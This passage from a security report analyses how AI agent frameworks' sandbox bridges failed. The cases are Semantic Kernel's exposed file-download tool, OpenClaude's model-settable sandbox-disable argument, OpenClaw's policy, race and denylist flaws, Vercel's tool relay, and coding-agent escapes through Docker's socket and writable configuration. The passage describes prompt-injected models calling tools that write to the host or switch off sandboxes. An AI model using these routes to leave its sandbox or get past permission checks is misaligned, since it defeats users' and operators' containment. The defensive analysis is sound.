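The hostile callers in these studies were already flexible. Scripts could choose among PhoneGap's bridges, and the other two studies assumed an attacker who could run any code on one side of the boundary. A steered model is usually a weaker attacker. The key-recovery attack on Intel's runtime required hundreds of encryptions, each interrupted at exactly the right instruction. A paragraph hidden in a web page is unlikely to get a model to do this through ordinary tool calls. Code in an agent's sandbox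 might come closer if it can call a bridge directly, and in that case the older studies apply with little change.

AI agents differ from earlier software in how an attacker gains control. An attacker needs a flaw that lets them run code inside a compartment to control it. They had to get a script into a page to control a PhoneGap app, perhaps by buying an advertisement. Plain-language instructions may be enough to control an agent, even without a programming error to exploit.

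This makes checks on the caller's identity much less useful. NoFrak works because a hostile advertisement and the app's own page have different origins. A steered agent has no separate origin and, as with TanStack's bridge, already holds the token. PhoneGap had a similar problem with scripts that advertising brokers supplied and developers included directly in their own pages. The browser treated those scripts as the app's own code, so Georgiev and colleagues had to assume that the brokers were honest.

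Android Developers advise that an app can generally trust messages from an approved origin, "eliminating the need for rigorous payload validation in most standard implementations." That may be reasonable if the app's developer wrote every script on the page, but it would be bad advice for an agent's tools, where the approved caller may be passing an argument taken from a stranger's email.

Checks on the arguments themselves carry over better. There is a definite answer to whether an address lies outside an enclave or a file path stays inside a permitted folder, although the address check proved difficult to program. No such test exists for an email's recipient if the user may write to anyone.

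## A file-transfer function exposed by mistake: the Semantic Kernel case

Semantic Kernel mistakenly offered the model a function that saved files on the host without checking the path. The flaw is CVE-2026-25592 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft published a security advisory on GitHub on 6 February 2026 and a fuller account on 7 May.

### How a helper function became a tool

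Semantic Kernel includes a component called `SessionsPythonPlugin`, which lets an agent run Python code in Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions. These are sandboxes in Microsoft's cloud, each with its own file system. The agent program runs elsewhere, perhaps on a company's server or a developer's laptop, so the plugin also has host functions that move files into and out of the session. In the version for .NET, Microsoft's platform for languages such as C#, these functions are `UploadFileAsync` and `DownloadFileAsync`.

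Developers can call both functions from their own code. In a migration guide for the plugin, Microsoft (2025) gives an example that uploads a document from a path on the C drive. The path is written in the source code, so nobody can change it by steering the model.

A function becomes a tool in Semantic Kernel when a programmer puts the label `[KernelFunction]` above it. Labels of this kind, called attributes, don't change what a function does, but other software can look for them. This one works as follows:

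1. A developer adds a plugin to an agent.
2. The framework goes through the plugin's functions and picks out those with the label.
3. It builds a tool schema for each from the function's name, description and parameters.
4. It sends the schemas to the model and runs whichever of these functions the model calls.

According to Microsoft, `DownloadFileAsync` had this label by accident. The label works much like the mark Android developers put on methods that web pages may call. Because the framework writes the schema automatically, one stray line of source code was enough to offer the function to the model, along with a description of how to use it.

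The function's `localFilePath` parameter sets where on the host the file will go. `DownloadFileAsync` passed this path directly to `File.WriteAllBytes`, a standard .NET function that creates a file or overwrites the one already there. The model therefore controlled the path, limited only by where the agent program's account could write.

Microsoft had worked on the plugin's security less than a year earlier. Microsoft's *Semantic Kernel* (2025), posted on 16 May 2025, describes new integration tests and a new way to control which internet domains the plugin could send requests to, but mentions no limit on host paths. The migration guide for the same update renames an upload parameter from `remoteFilePath` to `remoteFileName`. Developers would now supply just a name for the file in the sandbox, but they still supplied a full path on the host, where a wrong path can do far more damage.

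Ordinary testing would probably not have caught the mistake, because a test that downloaded a file to a chosen folder would have passed with or without the label. Finding the mistake required someone to look at the list of tools the model received and ask why this function was on it.

### From copying a file to controlling the host

The model could already run code in the sandbox, so it could create a file with any contents. The download function also let it choose where on the host to put that file. Either ability alone would have been much less dangerous. A harmful program that stays in the sandbox can't affect the host, and a download function without code execution could copy only files that were already in the sandbox. The sandbox held throughout, because the agent program fetched the file and wrote it to disk.

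Copying a file to a computer doesn't run it, but computers run some files automatically. Microsoft gives the example of the Windows Startup folder, whose contents run when a user signs in. Windows can't distinguish a file that a model chose to put there from any other. Working out reachable authority therefore has to include what other programs do with a tool's results.

Microsoft calls the result full host compromise, but the extent of the damage depends on how the host is set up. A program in the Startup folder runs with the rights of the person who signs in, and the agent program can put it there only if its own account can write to that folder. The Startup folder matters less on a server where nobody signs in, although servers also run many other files automatically, including the application's own. If the operator had run the agent under an account that could write only to one data folder,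 the same flaw would have done much less damage.

The upload function allowed the reverse, copying files from the host into the sandbox. In both the .NET and Python versions, it accepted any path on the host, including paths to SSH keys and stored credentials. Code in the session could then print the file's contents, which would go back to the model. An attacker chatting with the agent could read the secret in its reply. An attacker who had only planted text in a document would need another way to get the secret out, such as a tool that sends messages or a sandbox with internet access.

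### Severity and fixed versions

The advisory's severity score varies by source. MITRE's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026), the official CVE record, gives 10 out of 10. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-25592* lists that score, which came from GitHub, alongside a 9.9 from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the national vulnerability database.

GitHub and NIST both rated the flaw as easy to exploit over a network by someone with low privileges, without any action by a user. They also rated the possible damage as high and as spreading beyond the faulty component. The standard formula, CVSS 3.1, turns these ratings into 3.11 points for ease of attack and 6.05 for impact. It multiplies the total by 1.08 because the damage spreads, which gives 9.89, and rounds up to 9.9. The score would be 10 if the attacker needed no privileges. That could be true of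 someone who hides instructions in a document that the agent later reads, but GitHub and NIST did not rate the flaw that way.

The records also differed on which version fixed the flaw, and this mattered more to users. Lutra Security's *Semantic Kernel has an Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) preserves the CVE record as of 6 February, which lists .NET version 1.70.0 as the fixed version. GitHub's update of 18 February changed this to 1.71.0.

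The order of changes in the project's source code shows that 1.71.0 is right. NewReleases, a service that tracks software releases, lists the security change after the version number changed to 1.70.0 and before it changed to 1.71.0. The changes on either side of the security change both appear in NewReleases' list of what was new in 1.71.0, *github microsoft/semantic-kernel dotnet-1.71.0*.

Version 1.71.0 came out around 17 February, about eleven days after the advisory. Until then, a .NET developer who followed the original record would have upgraded to 1.70.0 and still had the flaw. The list of changes for 1.71.0 omits the security change, probably because that change's title begins with "Python", although the advisory links to it as part of the repair for .NET. In June, after the correction, Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25592* still had "< 1.70.0" in its heading, above a description that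 gave 1.71.0.

GCVE's *GHSA-2WW3-72RP-WPP4* (2026), a copy of the advisory, lists the package as `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Plugins.Core` in the text but as `Microsoft.SemanticKernel.Core` in the data that automated scanners read. Developers who use both packages don't need to work out which name is right if they upgrade both.

Python developers could easily have concluded that the flaw didn't concern them. The advisory's title mentions only .NET, as does the section on who is affected in Microsoft's May account, though that account also says the Python upload function accepted any path. The advisory's data does list Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026), a record for the Python package, gives the same version but appeared only on 29 June, nearly five months after the advisory. Version 1.39.3 fixes this flaw, but 1.39.4 is the better choice because it also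 fixes CVE-2026-26030, a code-injection flaw in the framework that didn't cross a sandbox boundary.

### What each fix closes

Microsoft removed the `[KernelFunction]` label from `DownloadFileAsync`, so the framework no longer offers the function to the model, and an injected instruction can't make the model call it. A model steered by such an instruction can still create a harmful file inside the sandbox, but it can no longer use this function to move the file to the host.

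Microsoft also added a path check for developers who call the function from their own code. The check first canonicalizes the path, or converts it to its full, plain form, because a path can start in a permitted folder and then use `..` to leave it. The check then refuses any path outside an allowlist of folders.

Under the new settings described in Miggo's *CVE-2026-25592*, developers list the permitted folders separately for uploads and downloads, and uploads stay off until a developer sets `EnableDangerousFileUploads` to true. Microsoft calls the upload protections "opt-in", but by Miggo's description it is the uploads that developers have to switch on.

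When canonicalizing a path, Python's `os.path.realpath` follows symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to a file or folder elsewhere, but .NET's `Path.GetFullPath` does not. In .NET, a link inside a permitted folder could therefore lead outside it unless other code checks for links. It is safest to permit only folders where neither the agent nor its users can create links.

For developers who couldn't upgrade, the advisory suggested a function invocation filter, which is code that Semantic Kernel runs before each tool call to inspect the arguments and, if necessary, refuse the call. Developers had to write the filter themselves and have it compare `localFilePath` with an allowlist on every upload and download. This per-call authorization was the only repair the advisory offered .NET developers until 1.71.0 came out, and its quality depended on each developer. A filter that compared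 only the beginning of a path would have accepted a folder called `reports-private` when only `reports` was allowed, the same mistake PhoneGap made with domain names.

| Route | Label removed | Path check and settings | Interim filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model calls the .NET download function | Closed | Would limit it to permitted folders | Limits it to permitted folders |
| Model calls an upload function | Reported only for downloads | Off by default, then limited to permitted folders | Limits it to permitted folders |
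| Developer's code calls either function directly | No effect | Limits it to permitted folders | No effect |

The filter has no effect in the last row because it runs only on calls made through the framework, and ordinary code can call the function directly.

It is less clear whether the model can still call the upload function. Microsoft describes removing the label only from the download function, but also writes that the updates stop the model from triggering "these functions". A developer who turns uploads on can find out by checking the schemas the agent program sends.

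Developers who call the functions themselves still need to limit where files can be written. Suppose a developer writes a tool called `save_chart`, which takes a file name from the model and passes it to `DownloadFileAsync`. The model can now influence the path again, although Microsoft's function is no longer on its list of tools. The path check still applies, so the danger depends on which folders the developer has permitted. Permitting the whole disk, or a folder from which another program runs files, would bring back most of the original flaw.

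The path check doesn't examine the file's contents, either. A downloaded spreadsheet may contain text that steers the next agent that opens it, and a downloaded script is still unreviewed code even if it is saved in the right folder.

### Path traversal or exposed tool

The official record classifies the flaw as CWE-22, "Improper Limitation of a Pathname to a Restricted Directory", in a standard list of software weaknesses. Programmers usually call it path traversal. In a typical case, a web server is supposed to serve files from one folder, but a visitor requests a path that leads outside it and the server does not detect this.

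`DownloadFileAsync` did not confine paths to a folder, so an ordinary full path worked without directory traversal. Two other classes on the list describe the fault more closely. CWE-73, "External Control of File Name or Path", covers the unrestricted path argument, and CWE-749, "Exposed Dangerous Method or Function", covers the label that exposed the function by mistake. Microsoft's diagnosis is closest to CWE-749, because Microsoft treats the exposure of the function as the root cause and the path check as an additional defence.

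If Microsoft had followed the classification and added only a path check, the model could still have called the function to write any content to the permitted folders and overwrite the files there. A developer who permitted a folder for the application's own use would also have opened it to the model, perhaps without knowing that the model could call the function.

Removing only the label would have stopped the model from calling the download function, but a developer's code could still have passed the function an unsafe path, and uploads would have remained unrestricted.

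The official class fits the upload function reasonably well. An agent that analyses a user's files has a good reason to upload them, and Microsoft doesn't describe exposing this function as a mistake. The function lacked a limit on which files it could upload. One CVE number covers both functions, so any single class would fit one of them poorly.

The choice of class affects what developers learn from the case, because other databases repeat it. Wiz's *CVE-2026-25592* gives path traversal as the root cause. Miggo does too, and its description of the patch mentions the path checks and settings but not the removal of the label. A developer who read only these entries might check how an application handles paths but not which functions the model can call. That check would miss a tool that deletes customer accounts or issues refunds, because such a tool needs no path.

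### What one case can show

The case shows that a widely known framework shipped with this weakness. Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product, and the code changes are consistent with its account. The mechanism is also fairly clear, because removing one label made the function unavailable to the model without changing the sandbox.

The number of exposed applications is unknown. Semantic Kernel has more than 27,000 stars on GitHub, but many people who starred it will never have used this plugin. An application was at risk from the download route only if it used the .NET version, loaded the plugin, let the model call the plugin's functions and ran under an account with useful write access.

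Microsoft also gives no success rate for the attack. It explains how a steered model could combine the two tools, but doesn't name a model that did so or say how many attempts it took. A current model might refuse most such instructions.

There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw in an attack. On 9 February, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" for exploitation in the CVE record, meaning that it knew of no attacks and no public demonstration of how to carry one out. That was only three days after the advisory, but in August, according to Wiz's entry, the flaw was still absent from CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA also judged in February that an attacker couldn't easily automate the attack, but that a successful one would give total control of the affected software.

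CVELogic's *CVE-2026-25592* (2026) gave a more alarming assessment in June. It reported that the flaw's EPSS score had risen by 1.90 percentage points in a day, to 1.95 percent, and interpreted the rise as a sign of growing interest among attackers. EPSS is a statistical forecast of the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, so the new score meant about one chance in fifty. A score can also rise suddenly because new information was added to the forecast, even if attackers' behavior hasn't changed.

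The lack of reported attacks is fairly weak evidence that none took place, because this kind of attack would be easy to miss. Saving a downloaded file is normal behaviour for an agent program. Microsoft advises security teams to watch for agents that put scripts in Startup folders, but its published search queries look for suspicious programs started by the agent process. They would probably miss a file that Windows runs at sign-in, because the agent process didn't start it. As published, the queries also cover only the previous 30 days. A team that ran them on 7 May would have searched back to early April, well after the days in February when .NET developers were waiting for the fixed version.

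## Advisories where the bridge was intended but its check failed

Microsoft could fix Semantic Kernel's download function by removing it from the model's list of tools, because nobody had meant to put it there. Most bridges are intentional. A coding agent sometimes needs to run a command that its sandbox would block, and a personal assistant needs to act on its user's machine. The developer has to keep such a bridge and rely on a check to separate permitted calls from forbidden ones. Advisories and security research from February to July 2026 describe six ways such a check can fail. The main cases come from the coding agent OpenClaude, the personal assistant OpenClaw, and Vercel's AI SDK, a library for building AI applications.

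### A security setting offered as an argument

OpenClaude is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. According to MITRE's *OpenClaude* (2026), the official record of CVE-2026-42074, its tool for running shell commands had an argument called `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The argument was part of the tool schema, so the model could set it to true on any call. A separate setting, `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, controlled whether the argument took effect, and its default allowed this. A model steered by prompt injection could therefore run any command on the host.

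OpenClaude's own threat model classifies the language model as untrusted, yet the schema included an argument that let the model turn the sandbox off. The argument's name includes a warning against using it, but that doesn't stop a model that is following someone else's instructions.

The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10, a critical rating. GitLab's *OpenClaude Sandbox Bypass via Model-Controlled `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` Input* (2026) dates from 12 May, three weeks before the official record. Version 0.5.1 fixes the flaw. Both records link to the code change but don't describe it, and several fixes were possible. Removing the argument from the schema would protect everyone but leave no way to run a command that fails in the sandbox, while changing the default would protect only users who didn't change it back.

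Claude Code has an argument and a setting with the same names, and its setting is also on by default, but a person normally answers the model's request. Anthropic describes the argument as an escape hatch for commands that can't work in the sandbox. When the sandbox causes a command to fail, the model may retry it with `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The retry goes through the regular permission process and needs the user's approval.

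That process first checks the user's saved permission rules and asks only about commands the rules don't already allow. By this description, a rule a user wrote for sandboxed commands could also approve the same command outside the sandbox. Users can also start Claude Code in a mode that skips nearly all permission prompts, which would leave nobody to refuse the retry.

If `allowUnsandboxedCommands` is set to false, Claude Code ignores the argument and runs every command in the sandbox, except those on a list of exclusions. An organization can impose this on all its developers through managed settings, which override local ones. It can't lock the list of exclusions in the same way, so a developer can still add commands to it. The model can't use the argument to change any of these settings.

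### An argument that chose where code ran

OpenClaw connects a language model to messaging apps, a browser, files and a command line. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes a central program, called the gateway, that passes requests between OpenClaw's parts. Some requests go to nodes, privileged processes that run commands on a user's machine. Sandboxed sessions should run their commands in a Docker container instead.

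The tool that runs commands has a `host` argument, which selects where a command runs. GCVE's *OpenClaw* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, reports that a sandboxed agent could select a remote node and so bypass its container. The flaw, CVE-2026-42434, affected versions from 2026.4.5 up to the fix in 2026.4.10.

The route to the nodes was deliberate. According to the release notes for *OpenClaw 2026.3.31-beta.1*, the project had just removed a second way of running shell commands on nodes, so that all such commands would go through the `host` argument. This was sensible because one route is easier to guard than two, but it also meant that a single missing check exposed every node. The first version listed as affected in the advisory came out several days later, so the March change probably didn't cause the flaw by itself.

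The fix stops sandboxed sessions from selecting remote nodes but still lets other sessions select them. A tool schema that only lists permitted values can't express this rule if every session receives the same schema, because whether a value is permitted depends on the session. Code outside the model has to check whether the calling session is sandboxed.

The project published its advisory on 17 April. OSV's *Sandbox Escape via host Parameter Override in Exec Routing* (2026) followed on 5 May with a score of 8.7 (high). The score came from VulnCheck's advisory of the same title, which rated the possible damage to secrecy, integrity and availability as high. GitHub's ratings count only damage to integrity, meaning unauthorized changes. VulnCheck's ratings seem more realistic, because someone who can run commands on a machine can usually read its files.

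Suwansathit and colleagues describe a similar fault in an argument that set the gateway's address. OpenClaw sends an authentication token when it connects to the gateway, so a model that chose the address could have sent the token to an outsider. In one of the affected places, the repair discards any address in the call and uses the configured one. This is possible because a tool call has little reason to pick a different gateway.

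### A policy missing on one route

OpenClaw's gateway also accepts web requests to run a single tool. Snyk's *Escaping the Agent* (2026), published on 26 February, calls this endpoint a bridge through which a sandboxed session can use tools on the host. To decide which tools a caller may use, the endpoint combined five policies:

- a profile, which sets a baseline such as "messaging" or "coding";
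- a global policy for all agents;
- a policy for the particular agent;
- a policy for the chat group the request came from;
- a policy for subagents, the helpers that an agent starts.

OpenClaw has a sixth policy, which lists the tools that sandboxed sessions may and may not use, but the endpoint never applied it. A sandboxed session with valid gateway credentials could therefore use a tool that this policy forbids, such as the one that controls the browser, if the other five policies permitted it.

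Each policy can only remove tools from the final list, so omitting a policy makes the list longer. Permitted calls still work, so a test that checks only those calls will pass. Catching the omission requires testing that forbidden calls fail on each route.

Snyk submitted code that checks whether the session is sandboxed and adds the sandbox's lists to the final decision. Snyk gives no severity score or fixed version. OpenClaw's documentation lists the same five kinds of policy for the endpoint and a separate list of tools the endpoint refuses by default, but no sandbox policy. OpenClaw may not have updated the documentation to match the code.

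OpenClaw and Snyk also disagree about who the caller is. OpenClaw's *Tools invoke API* treats anyone who holds the gateway's shared password or token as a trusted operator of the whole gateway. It tells operators to keep these credentials from untrusted callers and to run separate gateways if they need separation. On that view, a caller with either credential was never confined. For Snyk, the callers include plugins and remote integrations that hold valid credentials but should stay in a sandbox. An operator who has set tool restrictions for sandboxed sessions would probably share Snyk's expectation that they apply on every route.

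Other OpenClaw advisories report the same kind of omission. GitLab's *OpenClaw's sandboxed sessions_spawn now enforces sandbox inheritance for cross-agent spawns* (2026) reports that a sandboxed session could start a second agent with no sandbox. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) reports that, by default, the tool endpoint didn't block the tools for starting and messaging other agent sessions. OSV's *Tool Policy Bypass via Bundled MCP/LSP Tools* (2026) reports that versions before 2026.4.20 could add bundled tools to the list after filtering it, so those tools bypassed the sandbox policy and the other policies.

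Suwansathit and colleagues found this pattern throughout OpenClaw, where each part of the program makes its own trust decisions instead of using a common policy check. If five routes each apply six policies separately, developers have to implement thirty checks correctly. With a shared function, they would write the decision once and call it from each of the five routes, and a new policy would apply to every route at once.

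### A denylist that its settings outgrew

The model can change some of OpenClaw's settings through a tool called `gateway`. Only the owner can use this tool, but OpenClaw treats the model as untrusted even then, so a guard checks which settings the model tries to change. OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) explains that the guard used a hand-maintained denylist. As OpenClaw gained settings, developers didn't add some of the sensitive ones to the list.

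The unprotected settings included some that controlled command execution, network connections, credential forwarding and the operator's own policies. A steered model could change them, and the changes could survive a restart. This is worse than a single bad call because the model could then do whatever the new settings allowed in later calls.

The denylist went out of date in the way Hardy had warned about at Tymshare. Suppose a program has 100 settings, and its denylist covers the 20 sensitive ones. An update adds ten settings, three of them sensitive, and nobody edits the list. The model can now change those three. With an allowlist of five harmless settings, the model could still change only those five. The drawback is that it couldn't change the seven harmless new settings until someone added them to the list.

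OpenClaw made this change in version 2026.4.23. The new allowlist permits changes to a few settings for prompts, models and whether the agent must be mentioned in a chat before it replies. It is fail-closed, so the guard rejects any other change before the request reaches the gateway. The advisory, GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr, appeared on 5 May with a severity of high, and its ratings give a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8.

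An allowlist can still include an unsafe setting. If a permitted prompt setting holds standing instructions, a steered model could leave an instruction there for later sessions. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports a comparable case from a scan of OpenClaw, in which an add-on told the agent to modify `MEMORY.md`, a file that influences its long-term behaviour.

### A check separated in time from its use

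Snyk's second finding concerned the functions that read and write files for a sandboxed session. These ran on the host, and a helper checked that each path stayed inside the session's workspace. A file operation went as follows:

1. The session asked for a file in its workspace.
2. The helper examined each part of the path and refused the request if it found a symbolic link, since a link can lead somewhere else.
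3. The host function opened the path, and followed any links that were there by then.

Code in the sandbox could change the workspace between the second and third steps, so the function did not always open the file the helper had checked. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It let a sandboxed session read or overwrite files on the host, even if the operator had given the session read-only access to the workspace or none at all. The race affected the ordinary file tools and the functions that applied patches and loaded images.

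Snyk's test succeeded about 25 percent of the time. If each attempt independently has that chance, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 percent. Extra checks could shorten the gap between the two steps, but sandboxed code can try as often as the file tool will run. Even with a 1 percent chance per attempt, the probability of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be about 63 percent.

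The direct remedy is to open the path one folder at a time, refusing links and keeping each folder open while looking up the next part inside it. Sandboxed code can still rename things, but the function already has the right folder open. Linux has a function for this, `openat`, but Node.js, the JavaScript platform that OpenClaw uses, doesn't offer it in a usable form. Snyk therefore moved the file operations into the container, where following a link can lead only to files that the container can already reach. The repair removed the host authority that made the race dangerous and, like Hardy's capability, does not depend on examining names correctly.

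The remedy for the similar race in Graphene-SGX is to copy first and then check the copy. This is harder here because sandboxed programs are still using the workspace.

OpenClaw's other file bridges also had races. In versions before 2026.3.11, the last step of a write could put a file outside the permitted folder, though still within what the container could reach, according to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026). Moving the work into a container therefore limits the damage from a race but doesn't necessarily prevent it. A second OSV record titled *OpenClaw* (2026), for CVE-2026-41296, reports a race in reads from remote sandboxes that was still present in version 2026.3.28. OSV's *Symlink Swap Race Condition in OpenShell FS Bridge Writes* (2026) and *OpenShell FS bridge reads pin and verify the opened file* (2026) describe races in the file bridge for OpenShell, another kind of sandbox that OpenClaw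 supports. Version 2026.4.22 fixed both, and the read function now verifies the opened file itself before returning any of its contents.

### A caller wrongly identified

Vercel's AI SDK can run the coding agents Codex and OpenCode in a sandbox while offering them tools on the host, much as TanStack does. A relay passes the agent's tool requests to the host. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and Lutra Security's *AI SDK OpenCode Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) report the same fault in the Codex and OpenCode packages, respectively. The OpenCode flaw is CVE-2026-64651.

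The relay had to verify that each request came from the approved helper script in the sandbox. On Linux, it checked the command line of the process that sent the request and accepted any that contained the script's path. This was poor proof of identity, because the program that starts a process can choose its command line. A malicious software package or build script could therefore call the host tools directly, to look up secrets or deploy software, without any request from the model.

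An attack needed a Linux machine, an active session with at least one host tool, and untrusted code in the sandbox. The third condition is likely to be met, because running untrusted code is the main reason to have a sandbox.

Vercel removed the command-line check. The relay now waits for the model to request a tool, then issues a short-lived, single-use authorization for that tool and those exact arguments. Sandboxed code can no longer invent a call or change an argument. At worst, by this description, it could send a request the model had already made.

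Like TanStack's token, this doesn't stop a steered model, because the model would receive an authorization for each call it requested. Host tools therefore still need to check each call against the user's permissions.

Both flaws received a medium score of 6.3, and their records appeared on 20 July. According to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, Vercel had published the fixes ten days earlier, in version 1.0.29 for Codex and 1.0.28 for OpenCode. NVD's description of the Codex flaw wrongly names the OpenCode package, but Lutra Security's *AI SDK Codex Harness Tool Relay Authorization Bypass* (2026) names the correct one in its title. The OpenCode record gives 1.0.28 as the fixed version in its text but lists all versions below 1.0.29 as affected. Upgrading both packages to at least 1.0.29 meets both thresholds.

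The security researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented these flaws at the Black Hat conference in August under the name CoreBreak, along with related flaws in Amazon's and Google's agent software. Google's software didn't tie a person's approval to the specific tool call, so someone who could insert events into a session's history could get a different tool, or different arguments, past the approval step. Google fixed this in version 2.5.0 of its Agent Development Kit for Python.

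OpenClaw had a simpler version of the same flaw in how it identified people. Suwansathit and colleagues count thirteen advisories in which its connections to messaging services recognized permitted senders by display name or username. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could change their display name to match a permitted one. The fix removed the name check and kept the check on the permanent account identifier. One of OpenClaw's tests for Telegram had confirmed that matching by username worked, as though it were correct behavior.

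### The six faults compared

| Fault | Main case | Score | Published in 2026 | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security setting offered as an argument | OpenClaude's shell tool | 9.3 | 12 May | Version 0.5.1; the records don't describe the change |
| Argument chose where code ran | OpenClaw's `host` option | 8.7 | 17 April | Sandboxed sessions can't select remote nodes |
| Policy missing on one route | OpenClaw's tool endpoint | None given | 26 February | Snyk submitted code that adds the sandbox policy |
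| Denylist outgrown by settings | OpenClaw's configuration tool | 8.8 | 5 May | Fail-closed allowlist |
| Check separated from use | OpenClaw's file helpers | None given | 26 February | File operations moved into the container |
| Caller wrongly identified | Vercel's tool relay | 6.3 | 20 July | One-time authorization for each call |

The scores are a poor guide to which fault is worst. OpenClaude's record counts all the damage as harm to the faulty program's own system, while Vercel's counts most of it as harm to other systems, which CVSS 4.0 weights less heavily. Vercel's flaw also requires code already running in the sandbox. Scores also vary with the version of CVSS used. OSV gives the race in remote reads 8.2 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.4 under CVSS 4.0.

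A model that resisted every prompt injection would have prevented most attacks through OpenClaude's argument and OpenClaw's `host` option and configuration tool, because the model had to make the harmful call. It would not have stopped attacks through Vercel's relay, where sandboxed code could act without the model. It would also have helped little with OpenClaw's tool endpoint if a plugin sent the request itself, or with the file race, where the model's request could be legitimate.

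Other faults don't fit the table. OpenClaw checks a command's text to decide whether the command is on an allowlist, and Suwansathit and colleagues count 77 advisories against this part of the program. The same action can be written in many ways in a shell, and the check didn't recognize them all.

### What advisories cannot show

These cases are good evidence that the faults existed, since most of the descriptions come from the projects themselves or from the people who wrote the fixes. They are much weaker evidence of how common the faults are, because an advisory records a flaw that someone looked for, found and reported, and nobody publishes a record of the bridges that were inspected and found to work.

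OpenClaw supplied four of the six main cases, but an unusual number of people were examining it. Suwansathit and colleagues count 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, in three waves. The first brought about four a day, the second twelve or thirteen a day over twelve days in late February, and the third about five a day. The February rise is better explained by the number of researchers looking at the software than by a sudden drop in its quality, and a less popular agent with the same faults might have no advisories. Suwansathit and colleagues assign 69 of the 470 to the step where the agent's decisions become tool calls and 39 to the container boundary, but these shares also depend on where researchers chose to look.

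The count also depends on each project's rules. OpenClaude and OpenClaw both class the model as untrusted, so a setting that the model could change counted as a vulnerability. A project that trusted its model could call the same behaviour a feature. *Auditable Agents* describes an automated scan of OpenClaw that produced 680 findings. The scanner classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because they reflected the trust that OpenClaw deliberately places in plugins. OpenClaw's rules also exclude prompt injection that doesn't cross a boundary.

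Individual advisories can also understate the danger. Suwansathit and colleagues found three OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, that together let a model's tool call run code on the host.

There is little evidence of actual attacks. CISA's entry for the OpenClaude flaw records a public demonstration but no known attacks. CISA made that assessment about two hours after the official record appeared, so it doesn't cover later use. For Vercel's Codex flaw, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-61722* mentions reports of real-world exploitation but names no incident or source. trackr.live found no public sign that anyone had used the CoreBreak flaws in attacks, and notes that researchers reported all of them through coordinated disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately first.

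Attacks of this kind could also escape notice. A command that OpenClaude ran outside its sandbox might look like any other command in a log. With Vercel's relay, a record of the model's requests wouldn't show the attack, because the model made no request. To find such attacks, trackr.live suggests searching for tool executions with no model request earlier in the same turn. That works only if the logs keep both kinds of event in order. If the log entry for a model request were lost, the resulting tool execution would look like an attack.

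## What tests of shipped products found

Most advisories concern a function that the project already knew was a bridge. Someone testing a finished product can instead look for anything the agent does in its sandbox that changes the host. These tests reveal bridges that don't appear in any tool list, because the program that acts on the host may be an editor extension or a background service written without agents in mind.

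Pillar Security, which sells security software for AI agents, spent several months testing four coding agents: Cursor, a code editor built around AI; OpenAI's Codex; Google's terminal agent, Gemini CLI; and Google's code editor, Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reported seven escapes on 20 July. In almost every case, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote something that a trusted program outside it would later run, load or accept as safe.

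### Seven findings and four failure modes

Cohen and colleagues sort the findings into four failure modes:

- A sandbox built on a denylist permits every operation that nobody thought to forbid, and an operating system has too many operations to list.
- Project configuration often contains commands, so a settings file can be a program in all but name.
- A list of "safe" commands goes by the command's name, although its options can change what it does.
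- A privileged local service runs outside the sandbox and does work for any program that can reach it.

| Product | Way out | Failure mode | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Antigravity | Sandbox profile that permitted whatever it didn't forbid | Denylist | Valid, but downgraded |
| Cursor | Docker's local service | Local service | Fixed, high severity |
| Codex | Docker's local service | Local service | Informational, no CVE |
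| Gemini CLI | Docker's local service | Local service | Not a bug, already documented |
| Cursor | Python extension ran a file the agent could write | Configuration | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git extension obeyed settings the agent could write | Configuration | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Editor ran a hook the agent could write | Configuration | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Codex | "Safe" Git command could write files | Safe-command list | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
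| Antigravity | Editor ran a task file the agent could write | Configuration | Valid, but downgraded |

The seven findings fill nine rows because the Docker finding affected three products. Pillar's summary marks that finding as fixed, but it is fixed only in Cursor. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors patched and Google did not, but only three companies, including Google, make the four products.

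### A local service that does the forbidden work

Many developers use Docker Desktop to run containers on a Mac. Its background service takes requests through a socket, a local channel that looks like a file. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that access to this socket amounts to control of the machine, because the service runs with administrator rights and the `docker` command is only a client that sends it requests. Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control the service, because it can share any host folder with a container.

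Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, describes how this undid the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI:

1. The sandbox blocked the agent's own writes outside the project and temporary folders. It let the agent run programs and read files, and the user could also turn on network access.
2. On macOS, connecting to Docker's socket counts as a network operation, so turning on network access opened the socket too.
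3. The agent could then ask Docker to start a container.
4. Docker did this outside the sandbox, and its file-sharing feature could give the container the user's whole home folder, to read and to change.

All three products had started from the careful default, a profile that forbids everything except what it lists. Such a profile limits what the agent's own process can ask of the operating system, but it doesn't limit the Docker service, which is a separate process with its own permissions. Sandboxed code could do little by itself, but through Docker it could reach SSH keys, browser data and the scripts that run whenever the user opens a terminal.

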